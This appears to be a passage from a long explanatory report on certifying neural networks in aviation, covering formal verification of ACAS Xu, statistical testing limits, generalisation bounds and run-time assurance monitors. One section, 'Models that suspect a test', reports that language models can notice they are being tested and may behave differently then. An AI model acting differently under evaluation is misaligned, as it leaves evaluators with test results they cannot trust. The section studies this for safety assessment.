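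The verification tool Reluplex was tested on ten properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some properties were checked on one network and others on many. Two of them forbade the networks to advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft was directly ahead. Reluplex proved each of these for all 42 networks tested, in about 8 hours and 3.5 hours of computing. Another property limited the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property that forbade strong turns when the vertical separation was large. It found a counterexample to a property about consistent advice after a weak left turn.

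A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but a person has to decide which of the two to change. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slower aircraft, and 35 networks violated it. The engineers decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the property.

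In 2023, Cong Liu, Denis Osipychev and Cofer used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to check Boeing's collision-avoidance network. *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* is the source of Cofer's example of unintended behaviour, in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The verifier found this failure because the engineers had asked it about aircraft approaching from that direction. For aircraft flying in the same direction, they confirmed that the network always turned away at distances below 2,750 metres. The developers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than labelled answers, so the failure could not be fixed by correcting a label or deleting a line of code.

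### Storing the network's mistakes

Unlike most learned systems, ACAS Xu has an original table that gives the required answer at every point of a grid of encounters, so a developer can compare the network with the whole table. *A Safety Net* includes this comparison in the design. The developer runs the network at every grid point and stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks these stored answers first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

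In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built two such systems from HCAS and VCAS, which are simplified, openly available relatives of ACAS Xu and its counterpart for airliners. HCAS gives horizontal advice and VCAS gives vertical advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
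| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

At the grid points, the combined system always agrees with the table. Network quality affects only the size of the store, because a worse network needs more corrections. There is no separate test set, because the task is to compress a known table rather than generalise from examples.

This guarantee applies only to the grid. A real encounter almost always falls between grid points, so the system rounds it to the nearest one and gives the advice for that point. In HCAS, each angle has 41 possible values over a full circle, or one about every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead, so the two systems may give different advice for the same encounter. An earlier Safety Net by Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) used verifiers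 to prove agreement over continuous boxes of inputs, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to continuous ranges for future work.

The memory saving is also uncertain. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and note that current flight computers have about 512 MB. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems than ACAS X. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less in each case than the Safety Net as built. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB.

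Any large saving would have to come from the full systems. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system. They present their results as a demonstration of the method rather than a size estimate for a certified product.

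### The scale of verification in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, an international competition with common hardware and file formats. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest results cover thirteen tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

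The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

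| Task | Weights in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Road signs, weights limited to two values | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
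| Large photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are for α,β-CROWN. Progress since 2017 is clearest in the first row. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had timed out.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, but left 77 undecided for the vision transformers, which are among the smallest. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and a language model with 13 billion weights is more than 150,000 times as large as they are. The proposers of some problem sets had removed easy cases, so the success rates do not represent typical inputs.

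Most of the image problems concern a very small region of the possible inputs. A typical property is that the network keeps its answer when each pixel of one photograph changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original. In Cofer's terms, it establishes stability around that photograph but provides no evidence about generalisation to a different runway. The ACAS Xu properties are more useful because they cover whole types of encounter.

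Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. For one of the competition's problem sets, Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers for small photographs in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier was right on 83.5 per cent of unaltered images, and the tool could prove that its answer stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel for 66.0 per cent of the test images. For a similar classifier and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The network from 2020 mentioned earlier withstood known attacks of that larger size on 66 per cent of photographs, but this doesn't prove that other attacks of the same size would fail.

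### Properties that nobody stated

A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. The third possible result of training in the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), never outputs more than 1, so it satisfies the property that network A violated, even though it wrongly outputs 0 at (1, 1). A network that always outputs 0 would also satisfy the property.

The remedy is easy for this task because an engineer can state the full requirement, which is that the output equals x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂, and x₂ otherwise. Given this requirement, a verifier would reject both faulty networks. Nobody can write the corresponding requirement for detecting a runway in an image. It would have to define, for every possible combination of a million pixel values, whether the image shows a runway and where, and a program that contained such a definition would already do the network's job.

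Cofer describes perception as a strength of neural networks but also the hardest kind of function to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to state. He contrasts it with collision avoidance, where the inputs are few and have clear limits, so he thinks developers may be able to demonstrate the absence of unintended functions. But full specifications tend to exist for problems that engineers could solve without machine learning. The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, already had a working table, and the neural network only saved memory.

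Partial requirements can still be valuable. Collins Aerospace contributed the competition problems about the remaining life of a component, such as a bearing or a pump. Nobody can state the correct answer for every sequence of sensor readings, but engineers can state three kinds of property:

- a limited change in some readings must not change the estimate too much;
- when certain readings shift in one direction, the estimate must move consistently;
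- if the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

α,β-CROWN and six other tools settled all 62 of these problems and found 17 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a specific input that the developer can examine, and each proof rules out one kind of failure. Failures outside the three kinds remain possible.

For images, some researchers try to state requirements in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. In one set of competition problems, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers attached a second network, a generator, that produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so an engineer can check every position within a metre of the centreline, for example, without specifying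 pixels. The competition required the steering output to stay close to a simple formula. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving that the requirement held in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

Such a proof depends on the generator, which is itself a trained network. It covers only images that the generator can produce, and two numbers cannot represent everything that affects how a taxiway looks. If the generator's training images included no snow, for example, the proof does not cover snowy taxiways. The method makes an impossible specification manageable by excluding some real-world conditions, and somebody must then show that those conditions do not matter.

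### From ideal arithmetic to the aircraft

Many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Suppose an aircraft's computer stores each neuron's output to one decimal place and rounds halves upwards. At (1, 0.35), network B's neurons should output 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1. The computer stores 0.7 and 0.4 and outputs 1.1. The proof that B never exceeds 1 is correct for exact arithmetic, but rounding means the computer runs a slightly different network.

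Real computers keep many more digits, so their errors are usually much smaller, but the errors can still depend on details missing from the network's mathematical description. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down. Subtracting first gives 1. If this were a neuron's total, the order of the additions would determine whether the neuron was on or off.

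In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA list several ways an implementation can differ from the original network. Engineers may convert the weights to 8-bit integers, which overflow above 127. A compiler may keep an intermediate result in the processor at high precision, or round it and move it to memory. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The paper therefore describes four levels at which an implementation can match the original, from using the same mathematical formula to producing exactly the same bits.

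Exact agreement is costly, so they propose a budget for the differences. For the largest error on a set of test inputs, the calculation is

error of the installed network ≤ error of the trained network + largest difference between the two.

Suppose a network that estimates distance to a runway is allowed an error of at most 50 metres. If the trained network is never wrong by more than 46 metres on the test inputs, the installed version can differ from it by up to 4 metres on those inputs and still meet the limit. Valot and colleagues found that installed networks in several industrial applications could keep the required properties even at reduced precision.

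The calculation covers a finite set of test inputs, so it does not automatically protect a formal proof, which covers a continuous range. A developer could prove a stricter limit than required and then show that rounding errors are always smaller than the margin. Network B has no margin because its output actually reaches 1.

The verifiers use rounded arithmetic too. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated error in Reluplex after every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, one of the 2026 tools, is described as sound under floating-point rounding when it runs on a conventional processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even a counterexample can be hard to judge when it is very close to the limit, because another computer may calculate a slightly different output. The competition settles such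 cases by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment.

Verifiers also contain ordinary mistakes. In the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The rules accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and none did. But the people who proposed these problems had already removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

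Two other sets of problems address this directly. One contains known counterexamples placed where the usual searches are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was in this set. The other contains networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, so finding a counterexample means solving the puzzle. In the longer term, the organisers would like every claim of safety to include a proof that a separate program can check.

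### Proofs about code

Conventional software verification can already produce such proofs, but they have taken a great deal of expert work. The verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years.

Engineers can also prove narrower properties of code, such as the absence of memory errors. Every program must read and write only within its own memory, so engineers can prove that one does without first defining its purpose. The proof can follow the structure of the code. If a loop stops at the end of a list, for example, a short argument covers every list length. Proofs about separate functions then combine into a proof about the whole program.

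Engineers could prove the same kind of property for the seven-line routine that runs a neural network. The proof would show that the routine multiplies and adds correctly and never reads past the end of its list of weights. It would hold for both network A and network B, because they share that code, but network A would still output 2 at (1, 1). To rule out that output, a verifier has to reason about the weights, which have no loops or functions to divide the argument into manageable parts. Researchers are investigating whether they can use interpretability to find such parts. If proofs took less work, engineers could check many more properties of a network, but they would still have to decide which ones to check.

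## Can enough testing stand in for proof?

Nobody can write a formula for which pixel values show a runway, but testing a network only requires a person to look at each image and judge whether the network found the runway. If the network is right every time, statistics can turn the number of tests into a limit on how often it fails, without anyone examining its weights. More tests give a lower limit, but whether that limit applies in service depends on how closely the tests resembled real use.

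### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give it a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 1 in 20. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

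Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients had a stroke, the risk of stroke could still be as high as 1 in 500. For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation count as the tests.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies at once |
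|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A determined manufacturer could complete the testing in the second row, but nobody could complete the amount in the last. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, that gives the same 3 billion hours for its most demanding level.

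These figures assume no failures during testing. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Fixing the fault then creates a new program, and Daniels and Tudor hold that the count must start again unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier hours.

### Two papers from 1993

DO-178C avoids the problem by not assigning software a failure probability. Developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor).

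*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, makes the best-known case against measuring such a rate. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies tested at once would take 114 years to produce one failure. They then examined two ways of managing with less testing.

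Programs usually become more reliable as testers find and fix faults, so an engineer might fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the last faults are so rare that testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear.

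Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But nobody can confirm by testing that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures several hundredfold. Experiments at ordinary levels of reliability have contradicted this assumption. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

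The assumption that errors are independent also fails for the 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained from different random seeds. Each was wrong on about 24 per cent of ordinary photographs, so if their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 6 per cent. But two of them disagreed on only about 16 per cent of photographs. Even if one of the two was right in every disagreement, each was wrong alone on only about 8 per cent, so both were wrong on at least 16 per cent. Training a network three times and taking a majority vote would therefore remove far fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent.

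Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without a failure, should reckon

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer can start with more confidence if, for example, the developer's methods have worked before, but the same reasoning limits how much confidence that record justifies. If ten projects in a row have met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several such kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly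 enough to show that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that some people had cited their argument to defend the very practice it criticised, requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it. They still wanted engineers to use probabilities, but preferred a number that shows how little confidence the evidence supports. They also noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each answer is right. For a network that processes camera images of runways, the simulator would have to draw realistic runways in every kind of weather, which is close to the specification problem that testing was meant to avoid.

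### Where the chance comes from

A network whose training has ended gives the same answer to the same image every time. Its failures look random only because nobody knows which image will come next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, builds this into the definition:

failure probability = sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the network gets wrong.

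Pai expects authorities to require such figures for learned components, although they don't require them for ordinary software. By this definition, the failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings, so moving the same network to a foggier airport changes the probability.

Daniels and Tudor object to software statistics partly because a program's chance of failing can change from one run to the next. A program that counts its runs in 16 bits may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A network with no memory cannot fail this way, because its answer depends only on the current input. Another of their examples is more worrying for networks. A program that mishandles 29 February could have started on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and failed the following day. A network may likewise operate for years before it meets conditions in which it fails.

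The rule of three also needs independent tests, and camera images are rarely independent. Suppose testers film approaches to 300 runways, take 100 images from each film, and find that the network is right on all 30,000. Images from one approach share the same runway, light and weather, so the network will tend to be right or wrong on all of them together. In the worst case there are only 300 independent tests, and the rule bounds the error rate at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000.

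The same problem affects systems that combine several images. Pai's example is a system that uses a sequence of 12 images to warn pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. If a network missed the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses were independent, it would miss all 12 once in a trillion encounters. But the misses could share a cause, such as snow covering half the sign, and then the network might miss all 12 every time.

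### Conditions the tests never sampled

Littlewood and Strigini attach a condition to any prediction from testing, which is that the test cases must be statistically representative of operational use. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Let e be the share of operation that takes place in conditions the tests never sampled. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − e) × rate in sampled conditions + e × rate in unsampled conditions.

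The tests limit the first rate to 3/n but don't limit the second. Without other evidence, the second rate has to count as 1, because the system might fail every time in those conditions. The best guarantee is therefore about 3/n + e, which never falls below e, however many tests are run.

Suppose e, the share of operation spent in conditions the tests don't sample, is 1 in 10,000. For a system in constant use, that is about 53 minutes a year. After a million failure-free tests, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate is 103 per million. After a billion, it is 100.003 per million, so the extra 999 million tests lower the limit by only about 3%. Testing could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if the unsampled conditions made up no more than a thirtieth of a second per year.

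The system's true failure rate may be much lower. If it fails in only 1 per cent of the unsampled conditions, those conditions add one failure per million. But evidence for that 1 per cent would have to come from outside the tests, such as from a proof about those conditions or a monitor that recognises them. Developers also have to estimate e, the share of real operation that the tests don't cover. By the rule of three, showing that e is below 1 in 10,000 would require sampling real operation at 30,000 independent moments and finding that the tests covered every one.

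Network A, which adds two numbers when it should pick the larger, is an extreme case. If every test sets one input to zero, the network will pass them all, however many there are. Its failure rate in service depends only on how often both inputs are above zero.

### Bounds from the training data

Learning theory offers limits of another kind, called generalisation bounds, which can be calculated from the training data. The simplest extends the rule of three. A network that takes b bits to write down is one of 2ᵇ candidates that training could have picked. A bad candidate with failure rate p fits n independent examples by luck with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, but with so many candidates, some bad one may well fit. Allowing for all of them, a network that is right on every training example has, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most about

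(0.69 × b + 3) / n.

One of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 416,000 bits, and a million examples would guarantee a failure rate of at most 29 per cent. For an image network with 3.6 million weights, the same formula gives about 8,000 per cent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, since no failure rate can exceed 100 per cent.

Fresh test data give a much better limit. If the developer finalises the network before anyone looks at the test set, there is only one candidate, so b is zero and the formula becomes the rule of three again. Reusing a test set weakens the limit. A developer who tries 1,000 networks on the same tests and keeps one that passes must replace the 3 with about 10.

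Researchers have tightened the bounds mainly by finding shorter descriptions of networks or by giving some candidates more weight than others in advance. Storing the 13,000 weights in 8 bits each would reduce the bound from 29 per cent to about 7, provided that the network still fitted every example. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds of between 16 and 22 per cent for networks that sort handwritten digits into two groups. The measured error was about 3 per cent. Others have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for large image classifiers and language models, usually in compressed form. For language models, the bounds concern how well a model predicts the next token and do not limit how often it gives dangerous answers.

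The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wanted to know whether such bounds could support an approval, so it commissioned a two-year research project and asked for methods that would guarantee generalisation, completeness of the data, and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, called *MLEAP* (Machine Learning Application Approval), and reported in May 2024. They tried selected bounds on small problems and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions using ACAS Xu.

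The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gave some confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The researchers also warn that, on some measures based on the size of the weights, a network with a better score generalises worse. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of the errors. Their target for damage detection was 95 per cent accuracy, and they point out that an average does not show how the errors are distributed. If all the errors were on lightning strikes, the average would hide a serious gap.

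Even a tight bound applies only to new inputs drawn in the same way as the training examples, and it does not protect against the share e.

### Measuring what the data cover

If developers could measure how completely their data represent operating conditions, they could make e smaller and defend their estimate of it. The MLEAP researchers reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for ways to measure this and identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No method they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and they judged that all of them "remain fuzzy" and need expert interpretation. They still found the methods useful for organising an assessment.

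Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, suggest measuring which combinations of conditions the data contain. They give the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Data with plenty of white trucks and plenty of bright skies could still lack the two together. In another of their examples, sensors failed because of a combination of rain, the direction of the sun and the angle of the car.

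Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the possible pairs or triples of condition levels appear in a set of images, and it is far easier to achieve than covering every full combination. Ten conditions with four levels each have about a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of levels and 7,680 triples. Each image contains 45 of the pairs, so in principle a few dozen well-chosen images could include them all. Checking pairs would also have revealed the gap in network A's training data, which neuron coverage did not. If each input counts as either zero or above zero, there are four pairs, and the three training examples include all but the one on which A fails.

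But testing a combination of conditions once gives very little evidence about how the network handles that combination. A developer would need about 3 billion tests to show, separately for each of the million full combinations, that the network fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Testing combinations also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

### A statistical certificate

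In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing approval on statistical evidence. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system stays within the limit. Neither tool needs access to the weights.

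RoMA starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. It makes many random changes to the image within the permitted range and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed so that they do, the curve gives an estimate of how often the network would misclassify the changed image, even if it never did in the sample. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

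On small networks where an exact count was possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of it and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. For a language model given text with typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. Such accuracy is useful for a limit of a few per cent. But Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking camera limited to one failure in a billion operating hours. They report no measurements for this example, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

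The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3/t² images for a margin t at 99 per cent confidence. A margin of 1 per cent requires 23,000 images, and a margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. The rule of three, in its 99 per cent form, would require only 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

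RoMA starts only from images that the network gets right, so the certificate measures stability in Cofer's sense. A network that overlooked every pedestrian in a wheelchair could still score well, because those images would never enter the calculation. Levy and Perl also exclude unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions from the guarantee, and propose a monitor to detect them in operation. Their scheme would at least require authorities to state publicly what failure rate they accept, which Levy and Perl say no major set of AI rules yet does.

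### Millions of miles and a closed road

A robotaxi company can gather more operating experience than any laboratory test could supply. Suppose one company's cars have driven 200 million miles without a human driver, with 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough over that distance to make the comparison informative, and the cars drove on real streets, so the test conditions resemble those of ordinary use.

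Suppose several of these cars drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tries to get around the police cars holding back traffic, but nobody is hurt.

The crash record and the incident are compatible, whatever caused the cars to behave as they did. An injury rate counts only injuries, so a car that drives into a closed road and hurts nobody does not raise it. An average over all miles also gives little weight to rare situations. If closures of this kind made up one mile in a million, they would account for about 200 of the 200 million miles, and even consistently bad driving there would hardly affect the overall rate. The crash figures would be good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they have driven, but much weaker evidence of what a car will do at a police roadblock. A certification authority that asks about unintended behaviour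 needs evidence on both.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers of a runway-detection network can at least rely on an image having the same effect in a test as in flight. Language models, however, can detect signs that a situation is artificial, and may behave differently when they do. During safety tests, they sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test.

Such a remark means that being in a test may itself affect the model's output, though it does not show that the model would behave worse if it had no such suspicion. If real use mostly lacks the condition of being in a test, the unsampled share e in the earlier calculation could be close to 1.

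Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent safety tests. By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.03 per cent. If the model suspected it was being tested in 9,000 of them, only the other 1,000 resemble use in which it has no such suspicion, and the bound for that use is 0.3 per cent. Evaluators could look for those 1,000 tests by reading the model's written reasoning. But a model might suspect a test without writing it down, in which case even fewer tests would be usable.

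## Can a system notice unfamiliar inputs and fall back safely?

A developer who cannot rule out wrong outputs by proof or testing can try to make them harmless. Run-time assurance places the network inside a larger system that checks the network's behaviour during operation and hands control to something simpler when a check fails. The developer then has to show only that the network's wrong outputs cannot cause an accident.

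### The parts around the network

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a system that a more capable but less trusted controller normally runs. The standards body ASTM adapted it for unmanned aircraft in 2017 as standard F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), puts four trusted parts around an untrusted function such as a neural network:

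1. An input manager checks the incoming data. It marks a compass heading of 400 degrees as invalid, for example, and uses known models of behaviour to check that independent measurements agree.
2. A safety monitor compares the network's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
3. When something crosses the threshold, a switch replaces the network's output with that of a recovery function.
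4. The recovery function, or fallback, keeps the aircraft within safe bounds and, if possible, brings it back to a state in which the network can resume control.

The threshold has to lie inside the safe bounds because recovery takes time. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline and is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second. If the system takes half a second to react, and braking then reduces the sideways speed steadily to zero over four seconds, the aircraft drifts another 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 metres. With 1 metre allowed for measurement error, the monitor must act when the aircraft is 6.5 metres from the centreline. The run-time assurance has failed only if the aircraft passes 10 metres.

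ASTM also requires designers to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (conditions in which a monitor works) ∩ (conditions in which a fallback works)

If the monitors need visibility of at least one kilometre and the fallback needs winds below 30 knots, the network may operate only when both conditions hold, even if it performs well outside them.

### How the safety claim moves

The trusted parts must meet the development assurance level that the network's function would otherwise have needed. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a steering failure could be catastrophic, the parts that contain the failure must meet level A. Engineers can write these parts as conventional software, with requirements, traceability and structural coverage. One aim of the standard is to let developers upgrade the network after certification with few changes to the approval.

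The chance of an unsafe outcome is then at most

(network errs) × (monitor misses the error) + (system switches) × (fallback fails),

where the second factor in each product is the chance given the first. Suppose a network errs in 2 per cent of encounters with other aircraft, the monitor misses one error in 1,000, and it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the encounters that the network handles correctly. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, the limit is about 20 + 7 = 27 unsafe outcomes per million encounters. In unfamiliar conditions, however, the network might err every time. The first product alone would then be 1,000 per million, and safety would depend entirely on the monitor and the fallback.

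### Four places to monitor

Cofer's 2020 presentation on run-time assurance lists four places where a monitor can check for problems. The table shows how they apply to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft and to network A, which should output the larger of two numbers but adds them instead.

| Place | Taxiing network | Network A |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The image differs from the training images | Both inputs are above zero |
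| Internal activations | The activation pattern is one linked to errors | Both neurons are on |
| Outputs | The centreline estimate jumps further than the aircraft could have moved | The output is above 1 |
| State of the whole system | The aircraft is close to the runway edge | Depends on what uses the output |

The checks catch different errors. At (0.4, 0.4), network A outputs 0.8 instead of 0.4. The output check accepts this because 0.8 is below 1, but the input and activation checks raise an alarm. The input check would also raise an alarm for network B, even though B computes the larger number correctly.

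A better output check for network A would require the output to equal one of the inputs and be no smaller than the other. This check would catch every error, but a program that can make these comparisons could return the larger number without the network. Output monitors are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

### A taxiing aircraft in afternoon light

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace and its university and research partners built their first demonstration around an experimental Boeing taxiing system. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work. A neural network estimated the centreline's position from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. The safety requirements were to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and avoid unnecessary stops.

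Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The preferred one added up velocity measurements from GPS.
- The second used conventional image processing to look for the edges and pattern of the centreline. The system used it when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and also used it to correct the GPS estimate.
- The third added up accelerations from the inertial sensors, and the system used it only when the other two were unavailable.

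Errors in such sums grow with time, which helps explain the order of preference and the corrections. Over a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second shifts the estimated position by 3 metres, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts it by 18 metres.

A selector program chose the monitor with the highest confidence. Another program, the contingency manager, used that monitor's estimate to work out where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked, then commanded the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. The engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that the programs were correct.

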